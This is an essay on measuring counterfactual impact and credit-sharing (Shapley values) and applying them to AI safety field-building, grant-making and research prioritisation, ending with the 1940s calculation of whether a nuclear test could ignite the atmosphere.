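*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains why this isn't a paradox. We find the funder's effect by asking what would have happened if she alone had not acted, and the whole group's effect by asking what would have happened if none of them had. Each person's claim is correct, but adding the claims together is a mistake because the individual effects need not sum to the group's effect.

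Counting the same good more than once can make a wasteful plan look excellent. *Thoughts on the meta trap* gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who learns about effective altruism from a local group, goes to a workshop, takes career advice and signs two pledges. Five organisations each spend $1,000 on her, and she goes on to do an extra $2,000 worth of good. If she would have done none of that good had any one of the five been absent, each can correctly report that its $1,000 led to $2,000 worth of good. But together they spent $5,000 to produce that same $2,000 worth.

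The solution in Alice's case is to treat the five organisations as one and compare total costs with total benefits. It is harder to say how much of the result to credit to each organisation, which a funder might want to know in order to reward those that did well.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced a way of dividing up a joint result in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it:

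1. imagine the contributors joining the project one at a time;
2. note how much the total rises when each person joins;
3. average each person's figure over every possible order of joining.

In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000, and a project that costs $2,000 would produce 15 units of good. If Alice gives first, she adds 0 and Bob adds 15, because his money completes the project. If Bob gives first, the contributions are reversed. Each person's Shapley value is the average of their contributions over the two orders, which is 7.5, and the two values add up to the 15 units they achieved together.

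Now suppose that Alice and Bob could instead each pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. The two separate projects would produce 20 units in total, compared with 15 from the joint project. But if each assumes the other will contribute to the joint project, each has a counterfactual effect of 15 units there and only 10 from a separate project, so they may both stay with the joint project. Shapley values favor the separate projects, because they credit each person with 10 units for a separate project and only 7.5 for the joint one.

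Counterfactual effects can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero but a Shapley value of half the total. Replaceable job applicants are in a similar position. If an organisation creates a job worth 100 units and three equally good people with nothing else to do apply for it, the organisation has a Shapley value of 75 and each applicant has one of about 8. With a single applicant, the split would be 50–50. This matters for field-building, since training more applicants achieves little when a field is short of jobs.

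Splitting credit equally between two necessary contributors is partly a convention. In an economics paper on causal decomposition, Weitze argues that when one cause acts through another, both have a reasonable claim to the part of the effect they produce jointly, because the first started the chain and the second produced the result. Weitze's definition therefore allows any split of that joint part. On that view, causation does not require the funder and the researcher to share the credit equally.

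#### Credit and decisions

Sempere recommends that people choose what to do based on their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual effects. Critics have a good argument against the Shapley value even where people cooperate, though another EA Forum post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls it "indisputably correct" in such cases.

The argument goes back to Parfit's *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), which rejects the view that each person should count only a share of a joint result. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends Parfit with one of his examples. A hundred people will die unless you and three others all join a rescue mission, but you could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If you count only your quarter of the hundred, you will save the fifty and the hundred will die. You should obviously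 join, and you reach that answer by comparing the 100 people saved if you join with the 50 saved if you don't.

This is a decisive objection to dividing a result by the number of people involved, but the Shapley value can do better if the calculation includes what you could have done alone. When you join first, second or third, you add the fifty lives you could save by yourself. When you join last, you complete the mission and add a hundred. The average is 62.5, more than the fifty you could save alone, so you should join.

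Supporters of the Shapley value have their own objection. Suppose the four rescuers could each save 50 people by going elsewhere. They would save 200 people separately and only 100 together, but if each compares 100 with 50, they will all join the mission. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* replies that the rescuers have the counterfactual wrong. If one rescuer drops out in time, the others will presumably hear about it and go elsewhere too, so dropping out saves 200 people. If the others would stay on the mission whatever she does, she is right to join them.

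That reply is correct about what each rescuer should do, but it won't get the group out of its trap unless the rescuers talk to each other. A commenter on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* similarly says that a perfect counterfactual calculation would include the possibility that everyone involved does something else, but that organisations leave this possibility out of their actual calculations.

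Using the Shapley value also requires knowing what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved, and with thirty contributors there are about a billion combinations. Côté and Steuwer think this usually rules it out for campaigns with tipping points, since nobody knows which combinations would have been large enough to reach the tipping point.

The answer also depends on who counts as one contributor. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders persuade 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination programme. If the government counts as a single contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, even though its work is the same.

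For decisions, it seems best to use the counterfactual effect and to think carefully about what other people would do. Suppose the funder, the recruiter and the researcher could each reduce the risk by 0.4 units by doing something else. If none of them has started, they should drop their joint plan, because it would achieve 1 unit and they would achieve 1.2 units in total separately. But if the recruiter and the researcher have already done their parts, and only the funder's payment is missing, she should pay, because her money would achieve 1 unit here and only 0.4 units elsewhere.

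## Supporting other people's work

A person can support other people's work by funding it, recruiting people to do it, training them, or choosing whom a donor should fund. In each case, the multiplier is easy to overestimate because supporters can't see what work would have happened without their help. Most of the recent figures come from AI safety, meaning work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

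In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. The 2025 figure relies on Stephen McAleese's count of staff at organisations known for AI safety and leaves out many academics who do similar research without using that label. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, puts the number at two to three thousand.

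Nobody knows how much of this growth field-builders caused. 80,000 Hours credits some of it to the surge of interest in AI. Safety papers made up 0.3% of papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a detectable link to the field's own organisations, programmes or funders. The search for links was automated and will have missed some, but many people seem to have taken up the subject without a grant or fellowship.

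### Funding

Donations pay for salaries, equipment and working time. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) quotes several people whose careers depended on such money. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, began AI safety research in 2022 with a personal grant during his doctorate. He had worried about whether the move was financially responsible, and the grant left him with "no excuse anymore". He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, with starting capital from donors who care about AI risk.

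Crediting a grant with everything the recipient does afterwards is the crudest way to estimate a donor's multiplier, because the recipient might have done some of that work anyway. Julian Hazell, another of the people Bergal quotes, received a career grant and a fellowship before going into AI governance. He thinks he would probably have got there eventually, but much more slowly. If the grant brought his career forward by two years, its effect is those two years of work, not his whole career.

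Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, but other donors matter too. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving estimates that it can typically point outside donors to projects that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund some projects. This advantage disappears if Good Ventures would have funded the project anyway, because the donation then only frees Good Ventures' money for its next-best grant. The estimate may also be biased, since Coefficient Giving is judging the value of its own advice.

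### The Carnegie Corporation and the Nunn–Lugar programme

In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, was funding research at Harvard on who would control them. The Harvard group, which included the physicist Ashton Carter, finished its report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, that November. Carter presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and then to a larger group of senators.

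Within days the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Over the following two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,000 warheads. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons they had inherited.

The multiplier looks enormous because the research cost a tiny fraction of $400 million, but it probably overstates Carnegie's influence. Nunn already knew about the danger. Earlier the same month, he and Representative Les Aspin had proposed a $1 billion plan for aid to the Soviet Union, including help with dismantling weapons, and had dropped it for lack of support. Carnegie's most likely contribution was a well-researched argument that Nunn and Lugar could use to persuade their colleagues.

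Without that argument Congress might have passed the same law a few months later, passed a weaker one, or done nothing. The order of events makes it likely that the research helped, but doesn't show whether the research raised the chance of a law in 1991 from 30% to 80% or from 80% to 85%. The best-known accounts of the meetings come from participants, who are not neutral judges of how much the meetings mattered.

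People also remember this grant because it worked. Foundations pay for many policy studies that no senator reads, and a fair estimate of what such grants achieve has to include those too.

### Recruiting

A recruiter spends time persuading people, hoping they will work on the problem for years. Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, starts by comparing a little time spent on direct work with the same time spent persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of her life. If you succeed, you almost double what you would achieve in your own career.

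She accepts that this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and on how easily you can persuade people like your friend. Her main evidence is about persuasion. In 2020 and 2023, her team ran two similar surveys of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

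One part of the survey asked people to name the four most important influences on their current career path. They had no list to choose from, and some gave answers such as "my partner". In 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. These are some of the answers from the 329 respondents:

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | People |
|---|---|---|
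| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| MATS, a research fellowship | 2% | 6 |

80,000 Hours reports the result as "over 60%" and applies it to field-building projects in general. Bergal's 60% covers only projects her team funded, so the share of people who named any field-building project could well be higher.

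All of this is self-reported, and the surveyor was funding the programmes, which Bergal warns may have put them in people's minds. Her team also found some respondents through field-building organisations, which would tend to raise the figure. Bergal adds that the answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022 and are not a guide to what works best now.

A more basic problem is that the team only surveyed people who had ended up in or near the field. A student who spent a year in a university group and then became a dentist would not have received the questionnaire. So the survey can suggest how many people in the field met a recruiter, but not how many people a recruiter has to meet to bring one in.

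An important influence may also have made no difference to the outcome. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Bergal a list of influences that includes a *Harry Potter* fan novel, a summer camp, a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. He had expected to go into finance, so something on the list probably changed his career, but several of the influences might have been necessary, or any one might have been enough. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, guesses that being around people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. Field-building created a large part of the field if most of the 60% are like Nanda, but only brought people into it a little earlier if most are like Brewer.

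#### An estimate for one organisation

80,000 Hours tries to estimate the counterfactual effect of BlueDot Impact. More than 7,000 people have taken part in BlueDot's courses, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot, which has only seven staff, is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

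The 10% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At 1%, BlueDot would still have produced about 10 careers, more than its seven staff could have supplied by doing direct work themselves. This comparison leaves out the time of the people who lead the course discussions and assumes the recruits are as good at direct work as the staff would have been.

The figure of nearly 1,000 is harder to accept at face value. 80,000 Hours estimates that the whole field had just over a thousand people in 2025, so almost all of them would have to be BlueDot graduates. Even on Erwan's larger estimate, BlueDot's graduates would make up between a third and a half of the field. The most likely explanation is that BlueDot counts some jobs as AI safety that other people don't.

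BlueDot Impact says that it now has more than 10,000 alumni and that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. That 25% includes graduates who would have got such a role without the course, and people who sign up for a course on AI safety are presumably more likely than most to be looking for such a role.

### Should researchers become field-builders?

Bergal thinks that recruiting works, and that many of the marginal hires at large AI safety organisations could do more good by founding a field-building organisation or joining one early. Her examples of large organisations include Redwood Research, the evaluation group METR, the think tank RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

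The best evidence for this is the shortage of people who want to do support work. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, told 80,000 Hours that programmes would train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, but only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied when it advertised for somebody to help run it. An extra organiser there could therefore plausibly matter more than an extra fellow.

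When Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, about her claim, he said he didn't know how many of these researchers could found or lead a good field-building organisation, but thought that those who could should seriously consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt also thinks the work is underrated, though he puts more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. That may be easier to argue for, since working researchers have something to teach.

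Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Her survey doesn't provide one, because it is about the average effect of past programmes, while her claim is about the effect of the next person. In 2021 a university group might have been the only place where a student could hear a serious argument about AI risk. A student in 2026 can hear one on the news, so a new group may change fewer minds. But if more students now arrive already worried, each hour spent helping them find useful work may achieve more than it used to.

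The claim seems right for someone who is good at organising people and would be an ordinary researcher, but much weaker for a good researcher who dislikes running events. 80,000 Hours also notes that people generally find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than the other way round, so someone who is unsure has a reason to try direct work first.

### Training

Training programmes try to improve the skills of people who already want to work on a risk. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, publishes more about its results than most such programmes. Stanford students started it as a part-time project, and Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with $250,000.

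According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, each fellow on the 12-week summer programme received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so the stipends and computing alone come to more than $3 million. The mentors' time may matter more than the money, because many of them work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research and could use those hours for their own research. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year, which will need more mentoring, and a new track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

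MATS has trained more than 500 researchers, who have contributed to over 200 papers. It reports that, of those who finished before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have helped found an AI safety start-up that is still active. Other programmes seem to do about as well. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, a result he calls preliminary. More than 10% of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so some people appear in the totals of two programmes.

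Results measured soon after a programme can look worse. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers fellows who stayed on for extra months of research. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety and 17% had not found a job.

None of these figures measures a counterfactual effect. MATS chooses its fellows from many applicants, partly for their ability and their interest in AI safety, and many of those chosen would have entered the field by another route. Clay asked for help finding out how many. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of such programmes, found no sign that anyone had studied this.

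MATS asks its alumni what difference it made. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% said that the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. One wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without it, and Hobbhahn told Bergal the same. His account of why he founded Apollo is worth taking seriously, especially because he can describe what he did at MATS, which included working out a research plan and meeting the people who became Apollo's first staff.

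The averages are less reliable. According to the audit, only 46% of alumni answered the survey, MATS combined "possibly" and "probably" into one category when it asked about counterfactual effects, and it had no comparison group. A later survey has similar problems. *Where do MATS alumni go* notes that its 123 respondents volunteered, that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and that respondents' views of what MATS caused are subjective.

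The audit also highlights the 30% of alumni who said they would have taken part without a stipend. The stipend didn't affect whether they came, so MATS might save money by offering it only to those who need it. The training may still have affected them, since people might be willing to pay for a course because it will change what they can do.

A better study would compare the last applicants MATS accepted with the first it rejected. The two groups should be nearly the same in talent and motivation, so any later difference would mostly be due to the programme. This comparison would have been difficult when each mentor chose fellows separately, but MATS began reviewing applications centrally in summer 2026. Suppose 80% of the accepted group and 60% of the rejected group ended up in AI safety. MATS would then need five places to add one person to the field. Those places would cost $135,000 in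 stipends and computing, plus housing and staff, and would also take up mentors' time. That could still be very good value, but the multiplier would be a quarter of the one calculated from the 80% figure.

### Grant-making

Grant-makers use their time and judgement to decide which projects a donor should fund. Luke Muehlhauser, whose 2012 scheme separated meta-work from strategy work and direct work, now makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving. He estimates in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grant-maker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. That would pay dozens or hundreds of people to work full time.

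Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money for AI work in 2026, and it advises dozens of other donors. Muehlhauser says that when it hires one fewer grant-maker, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually stay in an account for another year. The most time-consuming work is finding a gap in the field, looking for someone to found an organisation that would fill it, and helping them start.

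Several commenters on his post doubted that grant-makers are the bottleneck. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million. He added that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, moves millions of dollars using temporary grant-makers who spend a month or two on the job. He argued that if they do it well, the work can't be so difficult that money has to go unspent. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, some would spend the extra money less well than its other grantees, and some are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. He also said that starting new organisations takes far longer than choosing between applications.

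Marcus Abramovitch estimated that the field has about 1,400 workers and 50 grant-makers, or 28 workers per grant-maker, which doesn't sound like too many to handle. A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving answered that the important number is how many people could be working in the field if funded. Abramovitch was not convinced, and wrote that if good projects are scarce and money is plentiful, perhaps some grant-makers should leave and start projects.

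The disagreement depends on whether grant-makers can reliably create good organisations, as another commenter, Aaron Scher, pointed out. He had seen no evidence that would justify confidence that they can. Muehlhauser says it has gone well so far, but to judge that, an outsider would need to know how many of these new organisations failed and how many founders would have started something anyway.

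More than 1,500 people applied, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Coefficient Giving says that too few applicants meet its standard and that its managers have little time to supervise new staff. So it could also relieve the bottleneck by hiring more managers or lowering its standard, though both options have drawbacks.

#### Why money moved is not risk reduced

A grant-maker who moves $30 million may do less than $30 million worth of good, because someone might otherwise have granted the money later. If it would have waited a year, the grant-maker's effect is to have it spent a year sooner. If a grant made now does 20% more good than the same grant made next year, moving $30 million now is worth an extra $6 million of next year's grants. The gain is larger if the shortage of grant-makers continues, because the money might then wait many years, or until after the catastrophe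 it could have prevented.

The extra grants are also likely to do less good than the average grant, and the recipients still have to turn the money into work that lowers the risk.

Some grants may increase the risk. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of Muehlhauser's commenters thinks that grant looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Measured by money moved, it counts as much as a new grant-maker's whole first year of work.

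### Has field-building done more harm than good?

People worried about existential risk helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. A commenter on Bergal's post argues that the three companies were, loosely speaking, results of field-building. If they count, the commenter writes, field-building has "probably been strongly net negative to date", though it isn't clear that they should count.

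One reply is that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The same movement produced a group of people who had been thinking about the dangers of AI for years and whom others could consult when the subject became urgent. That may outweigh the harm done by speeding up AI. It is fair to count both sides broadly, but doing so doesn't show whether the benefits are larger, and the person who made this reply still found it "pretty plausible" that the total was strongly negative.

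Another reply is that without the movement, somebody would probably have built advanced AI anyway, only slightly later, and people would have been less prepared for it. The strength of this reply depends on the length of the delay. If the movement brought advanced AI forward by six months, years of extra preparation could easily outweigh that. If it brought AI forward by ten years, governments and researchers lost a decade in which they could have prepared without the movement. It also matters whether the founders' worries have made their companies behave more safely than others would have, which depends on the companies' incentives.

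For someone deciding what to do now, the founding of these companies is mainly a warning. So much money goes into AI for other reasons that one more recruit will probably speed up its development much less than the early recruits did. But recruits can still take jobs making AI more powerful, and another commenter asked how often this happens.

A reply used invented numbers to suggest that MATS would be a problem only if its participants very often went on to make AI more capable. In its example, 10,000 people are making AI more capable, 1,000 are making it safer, and MATS adds 500 to each group, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But if the danger depends on how fast AI advances, 500 more people advancing it could do harm even though the ratio improves.

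It is better to compare the effects of recruits who go into safety with those of recruits who go into capabilities. In the MATS survey quoted in the discussion, 49% of alumni were working or interning on AI safety or control, 29% were doing independent safety research, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. A later commenter, apparently from MATS, put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at 8:1. At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if the average capabilities recruit increases risk by more than eight times as much as the average safety recruit reduces it. The commenter thinks one typical safety researcher makes up for something like 100 capabilities researchers.

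That comparison depends on putting people in the right group. Another participant in the discussion worries about research that makes today's AI systems behave well but won't work on much more powerful ones. Such research could speed up AI development by making AI more useful. The people doing it would appear in the survey as safety researchers.

The commenter who defended the broad accounting thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending roughly on where it sends people. He favours work that puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and opposes work that puts them where they will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. Applying this test requires knowing more than an employer's name. GovAI, a research institute that also trains people in AI policy, lists Google DeepMind,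 the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went in 2025, and someone at Google DeepMind could be in either position.

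## Studying what an intervention would do

Extra money or staff makes an intervention bigger, whether it is good or bad. Someone who isn't sure whether an intervention would help or do harm can study it before deciding whether to carry it out or support it. The study's value comes from the chance that it will lead someone to make a better choice, since it doesn't lower any risk by itself.

### The value of information

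Suppose a government could adopt a policy that has a 60% chance of reducing a risk by 10 units and a 40% chance of increasing it by 10 units. Adopting the policy now gives an expected reduction of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 units. This is better than doing nothing, so a government that had to decide today should adopt it.

If the government could find out for certain what the policy would do, it would adopt it only if it would help. It would then have a 60% chance of gaining 10 units and a 40% chance of no change, for an expected gain of 6 units. Without that information, the policy's expected gain is 2 units, so the value of perfect information is 4 units, or twice that.

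Researchers make mistakes, though. Suppose they reach the right conclusion 80% of the time, whether the policy is helpful or harmful. The chance that the policy is helpful and they recommend it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The chance that it is harmful and they recommend it anyway is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Otherwise the government does nothing. The choice is now worth (0.48 × 10) − (0.08 × 10) = 4 units, a gain of 2 over acting at once.

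This gain also depends on whether the government acts on the research. If there is only a 50% chance that it follows the researchers' advice, and it will otherwise adopt the policy whatever they find, the choice is worth 3 units and the gain halves to 1. Researchers who could reduce the risk by 1.5 units through direct work in the same time should then do that instead.

The study is so valuable because the policy might do harm. If the policy had a 60% chance of gaining 10 units and otherwise had no effect, the expected value of adopting it would be 6 units with or without perfect information. A study might still save the cost of a useless policy.

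The gain is also larger when the decision is close. In this table the researchers are still right 80% of the time and the government always listens, but the policy's chance of helping varies.

| Chance that the policy helps | Value without a study | Value with a study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the government should adopt the policy even if the researchers call it harmful, because it would still have about a 69% chance of helping. Only more accurate researchers could change the decision.

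One study can inform many decisions. If five governments face the original choice and all of them listen, the same study gains 10 units instead of 2. But if the researchers are wrong, all five will make the same mistake.

### Which research to do first

In the example, somebody has already chosen a policy to study. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, in an article for Convergence, consider what researchers should work on before that point. They distinguish three levels of research, from the most general to the most practical:

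- values research, about what to aim for;
- strategy research, about how best to achieve a high-level goal such as reducing existential risk;
- tactics research, about how to carry out part of a strategy.

Deciding how to divide money between nuclear, biological and AI risk is a question of strategy. If the plan includes reducing competition to build advanced AI, working out how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments is a question of tactics.

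Two other kinds of research support all three levels. Informing research investigates what the world is like, and improvement research develops better methods. A biologist who reports a cheaper way to synthesize genes is doing informing research, but it is hard to know how to respond to the finding without a strategy.

People who skip strategy research still follow a strategy, usually one they have never examined. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important. This can do harm, for instance if clumsy lobbying makes a government less willing to take existential risk seriously.

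In their model, the total value produced at each level follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the questions are vague and the level above is unsettled. For example, someone who doesn't know what to aim for will waste time on strategies for the wrong goal. Progress then speeds up as each result suggests new questions that researchers know how to tackle. It slows again once they have answered the big questions or found them too hard, and by then an extra hour does more good at the next level down.

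The practical advice is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". For existential risk, they thought this level was strategy. The goal was fairly settled, but there was still no agreement on how much of the risk came from each cause, when advanced AI would arrive, or whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. They would still keep some people at the other levels, partly because a moral philosopher can't easily become a policy analyst.

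The article proposes the curves without measuring them, and it also served to explain why Convergence existed. The model is also hard to apply because progress is slow at both ends of an S-curve. A field that has learned little in five years might be about to speed up or might have found most of what it can find, and the model implies opposite courses of action in the two cases.

A commenter called Max was more pessimistic. He thought many important considerations remained undiscovered, but that this kind of research had nearly exhausted the ones it could reliably find. He added that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. The best evidence for such research was that earlier work had led people to realise that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks.

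### Disagreement over goals in AI governance

AI governance, which covers the laws, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out, is a good test of whether strategy research has brought clarity. In 2021 Muehlhauser was leading Open Philanthropy's grant-making on the subject. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but less specific than a single intervention.

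They could not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make existential catastrophe less likely. He had used almost the same question in his 2012 guide as an example of what strategy research should answer. He thought agreement might have fallen over the previous few years, partly because more people had become experienced enough to have a view.

The lack of agreement made it hard to spend money well. Few people shared Open Philanthropy's concern with the very long term, so most of its AI governance grants went to people who did not. It could have funded many more such people if it had known which goals to support. Paying them to work out the goals was also difficult, because how a researcher approaches that question depends on which outcomes she has in mind.

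Muehlhauser warned would-be strategy researchers that several people, including himself, had tried for years without clearly improving matters. He suggested that most of them should first study widely and work in government or at a leading AI company. This would teach them what such institutions can do, and might place them where they could help when the most important decisions came.

Muehlhauser said in an online discussion that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". As a result, he funded almost entirely "meta" things such as knowledge and talent pipelines.

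Given his doubts, most interventions fall near the top row of the table, where acting is worth nothing and a study is worth the most, so it makes sense to pay for knowledge. The argument for training people is less direct, because someone still has to work out what the people he trains should do.

The remark probably applies better to governance than to technical research. An engineer who works out what an AI system would do if a cosmic ray flipped one bit in its memory is unlikely to make anything worse. Her work could cause some unforeseen harm, but that does not make it as risky as a law that rival companies and governments may respond to in several ways.

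### Do specialists agree more now?

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Researchers wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022, asking how they would feel about funding for 53 different goals, and received 107 replies. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and governments soon became much more willing to discuss regulating AI.

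By the following April, Muehlhauser (2023) could name a dozen policies that he thought would reduce existential risk. His list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, included licences for developing the most capable models, tracking advanced chips, reporting accidents, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. This was progress since 2021, but he warned that any of the policies could turn out to be harmful and that many experts opposed each one.

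He had also changed his mind about American subsidies for chip factories and AI research, which he had weakly favoured a year earlier. New analyses persuaded him that the subsidies were probably harmful, partly because they might bring advanced AI sooner, though he said that more analysis could change his mind again. Such research is useful even if it leaves a lot of doubt, because a funder who was about to support the subsidies can decide not to.

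Experts agree much more about what AI companies should do. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023. They found overwhelming support for assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous abilities, and letting outsiders audit it. Such practices affect fewer people than a national policy and have fewer obvious ways to backfire, which may be why they attract so much support.

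More recent evidence mostly concerns research priorities and the risks themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a high level of agreement about which safety research to do, but its purpose was to summarise points of agreement. It also acknowledges that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to improve how governments and companies behave.

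In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe meant a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. The panel also thought that sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks. People who accept all these findings can still disagree about which regulations are sensible.

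The most direct evidence about priorities comes from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, in which 59 people answered questions before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Of these, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents were divided over how much to spend on preventing AI itself from taking control, partly because they disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do more than 90% of today's jobs, would arrive. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

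One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, then given them essays promoting those ideas. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the essays could have had some effect, but thought many guests had probably answered before reading them.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, written as a guest of the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh says he still finds near-term policy "confusing". He found that some proposals look great until someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Tracing effects this way takes little effort and is worth doing even for a popular proposal, because specialists who learn from each other can share a mistake.

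### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make the air burn. The heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy they released could heat the surrounding air until it reacted too. If this process kept going, a single test would kill everybody.

Hans Bethe, another physicist on the American bomb project, quickly concluded that a nuclear explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Teller asked Emil Konopinski, a colleague at Los Alamos, to work through the problem. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* recounts that further calculations by Bethe and Teller supported Konopinski's answer, and that the first nuclear test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946.

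They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they lacked data, they chose the assumption that made the reaction most likely to spread. For example, they assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction, and that the energy released would stay in the air nearby.

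Even so, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and above 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. By their figures this would take more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel, even if no energy went to waste. In such a large fireball, the hot electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it.

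The calculation did not change the plan, but it could still have been very valuable. Suppose that the test was worth 1 unit, that igniting the atmosphere would mean a loss of 1 million units, and that the chance of ignition seemed to be 1 in 1,000 before the calculation. Going ahead would then have had an expected value of about −999. If the scientists would have cancelled the test without a study, a perfect study would be worth about 1 unit, because it would probably let them proceed. If they would have gone ahead anyway, the study would be worth nearly 1,000 units.

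A story later spread that the scientists had put the chance of disaster at slightly less than three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* relates that when a letter in a journal repeated the figure, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead in 1945 also had to consider the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

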